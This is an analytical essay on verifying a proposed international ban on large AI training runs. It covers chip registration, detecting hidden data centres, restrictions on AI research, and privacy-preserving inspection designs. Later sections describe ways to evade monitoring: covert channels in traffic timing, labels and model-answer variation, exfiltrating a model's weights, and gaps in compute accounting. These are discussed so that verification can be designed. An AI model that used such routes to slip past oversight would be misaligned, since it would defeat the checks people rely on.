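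A register updated every 90 days would still miss chips gathered and dispersed between updates, and about 130 chips can perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The treaty therefore requires 14 days' notice before any registered chips move, at home or abroad, and the technical body must approve the transfer. Inspectors may watch the move. Sales between member countries would normally get approval, but every company that upgraded a data centre would have to plan its deliveries around the procedure.

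These rules cover chips that inspectors already know about. To prevent a new, secret supply, inspectors would follow chips from the factory through testing and packaging to their installation in a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the treaty was published, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips, though he said the number was hard to confirm. Most of this production is in Taiwan, which could not easily sign the treaty. The treaty proposal suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a member of the NPT.

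Monitoring a few factories is narrower than registering thousands of chip owners, but the accompanying trade rules are broad. Members would need authorisation to sell any advanced chip to a country outside the treaty, even if the chip had nothing to do with AI. The treaty defines "advanced" to include chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. Members could still trade ordinary chips freely with each other.

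Inspectors could know the location of every chip without knowing what any of them was computing. The treaty therefore provides for continuous checks on how chips are used. These would involve some combination of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and records of computing jobs, some of which inspectors would rerun to check the records. The authors point out that every American nuclear power plant already has two resident government inspectors. If the available methods could not give enough assurance that the chips were being used lawfully, the operator would have to switch them off, even if it had broken no rule.

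For military and intelligence sites, the treaty allows more automated methods and fewer foreign visitors. The authors recognise that other members may find this unfair. The arrangement resembles the American national security exclusion in the Additional Protocol, except that these sites would still have to satisfy the inspectors that they were not training forbidden models.

The checks on use could remain limited as long as existing models were safe to run. In August 2025 the authors judged that these models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. Three months later MIRI cited anecdotal evidence that AI was starting to speed up development inside AI companies considerably. Once models can do a large share of AI research, inspectors would need to know what people were using them for, as well as whether a data centre was only running finished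 models. Scher and colleagues expect that to require more invasive measures.

Challenge inspections would deal with suspected hidden sites. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and no country would receive more than 20 of these inspections a year. Because a hundred chips would fit in a lorry, foreign officials could watch the site during those 24 hours and search any vehicle that left.

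The draft treaty bases these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. An inspection would go ahead only if the whole Executive Council agreed, whereas under the Convention it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The United States and China would initially be the only members, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. They are also the countries most likely to have the chips and skills for a secret project. The treaty's formal procedure is therefore weakest where the parties would most need it, although each would still have its own satellites and spies, and a veto might itself arouse suspicion.

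The treaty would also give the United States and China unusual access to other members' information. The technical body would have to pass everything it received to both countries, including registers and inspection results. If an Indian or British university declared its chips, American and Chinese officials could read the entry.

### Why registration is compulsory and covers old chips

A simpler scheme would register only chips that leave the factory after the treaty takes effect. Sales have grown so fast that new chips might soon far outnumber old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A secret data centre with one in a thousand of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would have about 20,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours. The problem would diminish over time, because companies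 typically use AI chips for only a few years, but a secret project could use the old ones in the meantime.

Voluntary registration would be easier to negotiate, but the paper rejects it because some owners would refuse and because even governments that cooperated would not trust each other. Chinese and American officials would each assume that the other country was holding chips back. The paper also estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and the buyers may be reluctant to report them. Governments could make registration more attractive by buying chips from their owners or subsidising electricity at monitored sites.

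In principle, software updates could make existing chips report their own location, so that nobody would have to register them by hand. But an owner with something to hide could decline to install the update, and a capable state could probably defeat the security of today's chips. Inspectors therefore have to find the chips before they can rely on such methods.

Even compulsory registration would leave gaps. Governments would not have to register groups of 16 or fewer chips. They would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of such chips and notice when somebody combined them. One of the treaty's drafters has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring altogether. Somebody who gathered 10,000 of them in one place could complete a forbidden training run in 28 hours. The register would make it much harder to assemble such a cluster, but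 it could not prove that none existed.

### Finding data centres from outside

Other countries would therefore want to run their own searches for hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, examined how the visible signs of a data centre change with its size. The table combines its findings with the running times and registration schedule from Scher and colleagues.

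| H100-equivalents in one place | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What an outside observer could see | When the authors expect to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very large buildings, major power lines and a strong heat signature | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers or large chillers beside an unusually small building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Day 10 |
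| 100 | 117 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Almost nothing: two servers of eight chips each | Year 2 |

Cooling equipment is the most useful clue. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Its computers need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and American commercial buildings of that size seldom have cooling towers. A site using a tenth of that power normally has air-cooled chillers, which are common on other buildings. A site with 100 chips has equipment resembling the packaged air conditioners found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

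Koopmanschap and Barten also report a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and none below. A university cluster was among the smallest sites it missed. This was a single experiment with public images, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but nobody had tried to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an operator who did try might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

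Electricity records have similar limits. A power company can easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but many cryptocurrency mines and factories also have one. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. A load of 100 kilowatts is much harder to notice because millions of commercial customers use about that much.

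Sales records can compensate for some of this, because they don't depend on the size of the building. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Once inspectors know who owns a chip, they can ask the owner where it is.

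Finding clusters as small as 16 chips therefore requires investigating people and their purchases, whereas the search for large data centres mostly involves examining buildings. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more and somewhat useful at 1,000, but list no use for them at 100. For the smallest clusters, they would have domestic authorities infiltrate smuggling networks, monitor the black market, and pose as buyers and sellers of chips. Foreign governments would depend heavily on whistleblowers.

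The paper's schedule also conflicts with the treaty text. The treaty gives countries 120 days to declare and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the paper estimates that tracking down those with fewer than 100 chips will take two years. For most of that time, countries could be in breach for failing to find clusters despite an honest search, and other members would struggle to distinguish this from deliberate concealment. The paper mentions that the treaty could instead set separate deadlines for each size of cluster, which would avoid this problem but give states longer to hide chips.

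### Is 16 chips too low?

One early critic compared the limit to the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the authors' assumptions, 16 chips would need 1,000 years for a run of that size. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe, so the critic saw no reason to forbid unmonitored groups of chips that could not repeat them within decades. Even after allowing for a tenfold improvement in training methods, the critic thought about 64 unmonitored chips would be acceptable.

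The authors replied that the disagreement was mostly about the training threshold. They want to prevent runs above 10^24 FLOP, while the critic had in mind runs 500 times larger. Their threshold implies a limit of about 16 chips, and a violator with 64 chips could finish a forbidden run in six months. The critic would first have to persuade them to raise the threshold.

MIRI argued that the threshold should be low because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would require. Researchers can predict fairly well how a larger run will improve a model's accuracy on its training task, but not which dangerous abilities will emerge, and better methods keep changing what a given amount of computing can produce. MIRI also expected a delay of one or two years before any treaty took effect, by which time training with 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model. It therefore set the limit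 well below the computing used to train the largest models of 2025, although it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

This argument supports caution, but not any particular limit. If uncertainty justifies 10^24 FLOP, it might equally justify 10^23, at which inspectors could ignore no more than one or two chips. Another critic pointed out that if 10^20 FLOP turned out to be enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could do it in 28 hours, and no register could prevent that. The drafters chose their limit partly for practical reasons. In his talk, Scher described an earlier draft with a limit of eight H100-equivalents. The published treaty doubled it to 16. According to the commentary, still lower limits become increasingly infeasible to enforce, though a return to eight remains open.

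Even the higher limit may be too low to enforce. MIRI admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable" and that it gave little weight to ease of monitoring when it chose the thresholds. The limit is still defensible as a legal rule, because most companies and universities would obey it and a violator who wanted to finish training quickly would need far more than 16 chips. It is weaker as a means of verification, because a government that ignored the rule could probably hide many clusters just above the limit.

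### How much of the breadth comes from the threshold

If negotiators kept all the treaty's chip measures but raised the ban from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a chip limit based on a two-year training run would rise in proportion, from 16 chips to 16,000. Most clusters of that size are visible from space unless concealed. University labs and small companies could drop out of the register, and police would have less reason to investigate individual buyers.

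A higher limit would also sharply reduce the number of sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. They put the number above 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 chips, at between 335 and 1,325. Going by these counts, a higher limit could remove more than nine in ten of the sites inspectors would otherwise have to consider, though the counts include many data centres with few AI chips and probably understate the number of larger sites.

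At the higher threshold, inspectors would still have to check what the largest data centres were doing. They would also have to monitor chip factories and large transfers, because a million untraced chips could form thirty clusters of 32,000, each able to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's earlier paper warns that a violator might divide a run among smaller sites, so inspectors could not safely ignore all sites below 16,000 chips. They would have to keep the total number of unmonitored chips too low for a prohibited run, or be confident that distant sites could not work together.

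This matches Koopmanschap and Barten's broader conclusion that finding hidden chips is the first task to become infeasible as the threshold falls. They find that tracking new chips and monitoring known data centres remain possible, although the cost rises with the number of sites. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and legal and commercial objections might make a low threshold unworkable sooner.

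Raising the ban's threshold would not necessarily narrow the register. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, both of which would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. Both would also require licences for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and for computers above a certain speed. Miotti and colleagues set that speed at 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and Aguirre sets it at 10^18, or about 1,000. Their bans start at a thousand times MIRI's threshold, but the smallest computers they regulate are only about 6 and 60 times larger than the smallest covered by MIRI's draft.

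## Why the draft treaty also monitors researchers

A ban on training above 10^27 FLOP would let inspectors ignore most small clusters of chips, but perhaps not for long. As training methods improve, states would have to keep lowering the threshold to stop anyone from building dangerously capable AI, and inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters. The draft superintelligence treaty would restrict AI research itself to prevent this, so inspectors would have to keep track of researchers as well as chips.

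### How better methods shrink the cluster

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. The largest cluster that inspectors can ignore then shrinks at the same rate. If it starts at *N*₀ chips and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, after *t* years it is

*N* = *N*₀ / *g*^*t*.

At a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, the limit would start at about 32,000 chips and fall to about 10,700 after one year, 1,200 after three and 130 after five, which is far too few for satellites to find reliably.

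At the same rate, the treaty's own limit of 16 chips would fall below the capacity of a single H100 in only two and a half years, and to that of a consumer PC one or two years later.

As training methods improve, developers could lawfully train more capable models every year without exceeding 10^27 FLOP, and one of these might eventually be the kind of system the treaty aims to prevent. States could keep verifying the same threshold with the same inspections indefinitely, but this might not achieve the ban's purpose, which puts pressure on them to widen verification even if the ban's wording stays the same.

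### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. It used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year, but some newer estimates are much higher.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the minimum computing used to reach each level of ability fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that weighted the levels by the author's judgement was about 60-fold. A reader who commented on the paper found a fall of 16- to 26-fold plausible for the computing needed to reach a given test score, but thought it overstated the improvement in methods.

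Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The table applies some of these rates to a cluster of 32,000 chips.

| Yearly improvement | Source of the figure | Limit after one year | Limit after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 16,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
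| 3-fold | Draft treaty | 10,700 chips | 130 chips |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 3,200 chips | Less than one chip |
| 60-fold | MIRI's higher estimate | 530 chips | Less than one chip |

The highest rates may not apply during a ban. They measure how quickly developers matched abilities others had already reached, which they can do partly by training on the output of a stronger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained this way, which kept 97 percent of the stronger model's abilities and took 3 percent as much computing to train. A violator trying to surpass every existing model would have no stronger model to train on.

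A limit on computing might also slow algorithmic progress by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that two changes account for most of the improvement in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more computing in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works like this, developers confined to small runs would miss much of it. However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the estimate extends their results to runs 100,000 times larger.

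These estimates are uncertain, but even at the lowest rate in the table, a ban would cover university clusters after five years, and the halt could last decades.

### From limiting chips to restricting research

Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if AI methods kept improving. They doubt that anyone could monitor all these machines, and think it would be morally wrong to try even if someone could. They would rather stop the methods from improving, although they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

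Another reason the draft treaty monitors researchers is the risk of sudden advances. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, or as much as two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery, or a new approach to AI that needs far less computing than current methods, could make the treaty's thresholds obsolete with little warning.

The draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions also cover methods for spreading training across distant sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The treaty's technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Member states could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did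 not advance AI's general abilities.

Chip limits alone would probably not stop this research, because much of it takes too little computing to fall under the treaty's chip rules. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also helped draft the treaty, listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 11 hours under the treaty's assumptions.

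The study probably understates how much computing power research requires. It leaves out failed experiments, innovations that companies kept secret, and all work on the later stages of training. The requirements are also rising. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier to detect. But researchers with fewer chips would probably look for ideas that take less computing power to test.

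### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher and colleagues think that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced AI development and that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A government could manage a list of researchers at the leading companies, but a list of conference attendees would include many students and academics who have never worked on a leading model.

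The treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview people who have worked on restricted topics or who work in neighbouring fields, and track where they are employed. It would also place auditors in some organisations. The drafters cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the treaty, because the centre offered scientists an income, while the treaty's monitoring would be compulsory.

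### Ways of checking research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that governments could use. Some are already common in other fields, and others still need years of technical work. The paper presents them as options and warns that "some might be undesirable upon further inspection".

| Target | Measures | Examples | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
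| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations | Researchers, officials and chip owners |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, employee-monitoring software | Staff of AI companies and laboratories |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code and data, and on what users ask models to do | Developers and users of AI services |
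| Spread of methods and models | 3 | Tighter security for training methods and for models able to do AI research | Developers and open-source researchers |

To find covert projects, investigators could search homes, offices, files and computers. Scher suggests that an international judge the host country had agreed to could approve these searches. Police could also pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who accepted. Scher ranks lie detectors and such sting operations last among these methods, and prefers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

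Organisations doing lawful work similar to the banned research would face closer monitoring. They might have to submit research plans in advance and let inspectors review papers before publication. Software on work computers could record what employees did, and some staff might have to work in secure rooms without personal devices. Many companies already monitor their employees' computers, but Scher notes that oversight by outside inspectors would be new.

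Monitoring what people ask AI models to do could affect far more people. Software would look for signs of banned research in users' requests, the models' answers and any tools the models used. Companies already scan for some dangerous uses, such as biological weapons work, and could easily scan for AI research too. They would find it much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the software had scanned every request. Users could also disguise their requests or run a model on unregistered chips.

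Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort on advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative. If he is right, governments might need only light monitoring to enforce the ban on private researchers. A secret state programme would be harder to deal with, because its staff would be following their government's orders. Other countries would have to rely mainly on spies and whistleblowers to find it.

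### When AI systems do the research

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need few or no expert researchers, so interviews and employment records would reveal much less. It would still need chips to run the AI systems and test their ideas.

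*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no known method can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If a company trained a model that could do AI research well, inspectors would therefore have to monitor the model's use even on very small clusters.

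Automated research might also speed up AI progress. AI systems that do research could find better methods, which would produce systems that are even better at research. Epoch AI considers this feedback loop plausible but uncertain, partly because a shortage of chips for large experiments might limit it.

According to Scher, one advantage of automation for inspectors is that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. This is a good argument for recording what AI agents do inside a laboratory, but a weaker one for monitoring public AI services, where inspectors would also see what users typed.

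### Privacy, scientific freedom and abuse of power

On privacy, Scher replies that automated tools could do most of the checking. A program could read a company's code and report only whether it contained banned research, and a human inspector would look only if the program found something suspicious. This would greatly reduce what inspectors learn. But other countries would have to trust that the program had checked all the code and that nobody had manipulated the result. Otherwise, they would probably ask for human inspectors to have access to the code.

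Scientific freedom is a more serious obstacle, at least in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech would protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too. If the government enforced secrecy on research, courts would treat this as a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it takes place, and presume it unconstitutional unless publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

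Judges reached different conclusions in two earlier cases about restricting technical information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. In 1996 another judge sided with an academic who argued that licensing rules for encryption software restricted his freedom to teach and publish.

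Mark and Scher still consider secrecy rules for AI research a sound policy, but they admit that the government would need to convince a court that the danger was real. The government had hard evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do, while the case for banning AI research depends largely on forecasts. An American court might therefore strike down the treaty's ban on teaching and publishing, even if it upheld the chip rules.

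The treaty would give governments powers to centralise AI computing, monitor training and track researchers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse them. They argue that superintelligence would be more dangerous to freedom, because if a company managed to build and control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. They propose to limit abuse through international oversight, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

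This reply would persuade only people who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect and that the treaty would prevent it. It also does little for researchers threatened by their own governments. The treaty lets a researcher's home state supervise interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but that state might want to intimidate the researcher. Offers of asylum for whistleblowers and their families would help some of these researchers. Scher's 2026 paper acknowledges that, without adequate safeguards, governments could use the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

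### Would a short ban avoid the problem?

Barnett's 2026 paper concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than "a few months". A ban could last somewhat longer without such limits if inspectors started with a large margin. Suppose they could reliably monitor every cluster above 1,000 chips, but the ban at first required them to monitor only those above 32,000. Training methods could then become 32 times more efficient before inspectors had to monitor clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips. That would take a little over three years if efficiency tripled each year, 18 months if it rose tenfold each year, and about ten months if it rose sixtyfold.

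A ban of about a year might therefore not require monitoring researchers, provided that inspectors could set up the chip monitoring quickly. It would suit governments that wanted time to negotiate or to test existing models. But researchers would keep improving their methods during the ban, so the first large training runs afterward could produce much more capable models than the last ones before it. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short to make superintelligence safe.

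States could also agree to a longer ban and revise it as methods improved. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. These changes expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them, so the United States or China could block any lasting expansion.

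Requiring consent would stop officials from expanding surveillance indefinitely on their own authority, but at each revision governments would still have to choose between inspecting smaller clusters, restricting research and accepting a less effective ban. Negotiators who wanted to keep verification narrow could settle this in advance by fixing the smallest cluster that inspectors would ever monitor and letting the ban expire once a dangerous model could be trained on a cluster no larger than that.

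## Designs that check large data centres without revealing their work

The draft treaty would let inspectors read the code and data of every licensed training run, but they might not need that access at large data centres. Since 2023, researchers have designed ways to check what a data centre's chips have computed while keeping its models, data and users' conversations secret. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these designs aim to raise the chance of detecting a violation without revealing anything a rival could exploit. If they work, a government could verify a ban at the largest sites while learning little except whether the owner had complied.

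### Sampling chips for traces of training

Many later designs borrow from a scheme in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, each chip holds a share of the model's parameters. Shavit would have the chip's built-in software copy them to the owner's storage at random moments, about once every ten days. The chip would also record a hash of the copy, a short string of characters computed from the data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same hash either, so the owner can't replace the copy later without detection.

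The developer also keeps a transcript of each training run, which records the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to the saved parameters. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors repeat a few short segments and check that each result is close to the one recorded in the transcript. They do this on computers that both sides trust and have no outside connection. They learn whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run was within the limit, but they don't see the data or the model.

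Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. A run of *H* FLOP that lasts *T* days needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, where *a* is the number of FLOP a chip performs in a day. If there are *C* chips in all and each saves *f* copies a day on average, a chip picked at random holds evidence of the run with probability

*q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*)).

To detect the run with probability *p*, inspectors must check at least

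*s* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

chips in every period of *T* days.

Shavit wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a violation within 30 days. For the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the formula gives about 15,000 checks a year at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and 1.5 million at 10^24. Shavit expects an inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the higher threshold would need about 15 inspectors and the lower one about 1,500. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The calculation covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because a copy saved before a run crosses the threshold is not evidence of a violation.

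The scheme does more to protect secrets than to limit record-keeping. A saved fragment of a model doesn't show how large the training run was, so if inspectors sampled chips used in a small, permitted run, the developer would still need a transcript of it. Developers can't know in advance which chips inspectors will sample, so in practice they would have to keep transcripts of everything they trained on monitored chips.

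Two technical problems also remain. The first is that scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which jobs should be recorded. Until somebody finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest. The second is that nobody has proved inspectors could always detect a forged transcript, and researchers have already fooled early versions of the test.

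### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large group of chips is missing from the declaration. A scheme is only about as strong as the task inspectors do worst, because a violator would exploit that one.

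The researchers, most of them at the American research institute RAND, interviewed 18 experts and identified six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle cover all four tasks, so a state could combine several in case one failed.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs a record of the code and data it used | Versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
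| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Sensors beside the chips | Power use and other measurements show whether the declared work explains all the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report what they know | Possible at short notice, but dependent on how many people know and how loyal they are |
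| Interviews | Employees contradict each other or the declaration | Possible at short notice, but dependent on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies recruit spies, intercept messages and break into computers | In use already, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They exclude smaller projects because checking them would mean intruding on modest computing clusters and even consumer hardware. They suggest that governments might set the threshold higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips.

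The design is narrow largely because of this choice of scale. At a third of peak speed, 5,000 H100s would cross the draft treaty's threshold in three and a half days and perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 25 times the threshold, in three months. The RAND design gives some reason to think that states could verify a high threshold without watching small users, but it doesn't show that they could do so for a low one.

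Half of the layers rely on people. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and a secret shared by so many people is hard to keep. But a violator could use a small, carefully vetted team, and automation is reducing the number of people a project needs.

Whistleblowing would work best if employees could read parts of their employer's declaration and meet inspectors regularly in person. This is a form of monitoring, but it would affect only the staff of large AI projects and their suppliers. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to an agreed list of topics. They also advise against developing better lie detectors, which governments could abuse.

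### An examination that releases only the result

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how inspectors could examine a company's computations without seeing them. The researchers deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, training methods improve quickly, and armed forces use AI for secret work. They still concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort, though not today.

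One design uses two sites. Simple, single-purpose devices at the company's data centre record evidence of what it computes. A separate facility, which both sides build, inspect and guard, then examines the evidence.

Suppose a company declares a building with 10,000 H100-equivalents and says they only run finished models for customers. Inspectors first count the chips, trace the cables and make sure nothing else in the building can communicate with the outside. They then install cameras and seals, and place recording devices on the network. Each time a model answers a customer's question, a device computes a hash of the exchange and sends the hash to the inspectors, while the company keeps the exchange itself.

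Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The company encrypts the matching exchanges, the model and its settings, and sends them to the neutral facility. Computers there check that the exchanges match the hashes, put the same questions to the declared model and compare the answers with the recorded ones. The facility tells both sides whether the records passed, then deletes everything.

| Inspectors learn | Inspectors do not learn |
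|---|---|
| How many chips the building holds, their type and how they are connected | The model's parameters |
| Roughly how much traffic the cluster handles | What customers asked and what the model answered |
| Whether the sampled records are genuine and follow the rules | The software and methods behind the model |
| How much of the chips' time the declared work explains | Who the customers are |

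Genuine records don't prove that the chips did nothing else. The company might train a model at night, when fewer customers are asking questions. Inspectors therefore also need compute accounting, which compares the chip time needed to produce the recorded answers with the total available. If they can account for 95 percent, the remaining 5 percent is equivalent to 500 chips running continuously. At a third of peak speed, those chips would need nine and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only five weeks to reach 10^24, the draft treaty's threshold. The gap could therefore hide a violation of the treaty every few weeks, though it would hardly matter under the higher threshold.

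Both governments would also have to trust the examination. The company can review the inspectors' software before it runs, but the inspectors need to keep some test questions secret so nobody can prepare for them. Limiting each result to pass or fail prevents the software from leaking much information.

Harack and colleagues consider adding human examiners for cases that software can't settle, but nobody can erase an examiner's memory. Examiners might have to accept a ban on working for AI companies or governments for several years. In an extreme case, they might have to live and work at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of AI examiners, whose memory inspectors could wipe, but it is unclear when such systems would be reliable enough.

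If the company also trains permitted models, it and the inspectors could encrypt each new model so that using it requires a key from each of them. The inspectors would release their key only after the model passed. A violator would therefore gain little from a training run that inspectors discovered only at the end. But a foreign government could also delay a lawful product by withholding its key.

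The method works less well for AI systems that use the internet. A neutral facility can repeat a conversation, but it can't easily recreate web pages and outside programs as they were at the time. An AI agent that browses the web could also use its connection to move data in and out of the data centre. Harack and colleagues say their design alone can't verify work that uses the internet, which is a serious gap now that agents do so much of it.

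### Recording or restricting a data centre's connections

The recording devices create another problem of trust, because a company might suspect an inspector's device of copying its secrets, and an inspector might suspect a company's device of omitting some traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that neither side has to take on trust.

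The gateway would sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world, hash the traffic, and send the inspectors only the hashes. Data travel through optical fibre as light, so a simple splitter can give each side a copy of the signal that the other side can't interfere with. The company can check that the inspectors receive only correct hashes, and the inspectors can check that the company hasn't altered them.

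The company might also try to hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in its technical labels. The gateway therefore releases data on a fixed schedule and overwrites arbitrary labels with random numbers. To create each number, each of the two sides commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two values.

Sampling keeps the later examination manageable. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing the deception, however much traffic the cluster handled. But the company would still have to store all the recorded traffic for as long as the agreement required, including customers' conversations that it might otherwise delete, even though the system would hide them from inspectors.

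The largest remaining leak is in the models' answers. Rounding differences in the hardware can change an answer slightly, so inspectors have to tolerate some variation, and a company could hide data in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable could stop most of this leak. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in April 2026.

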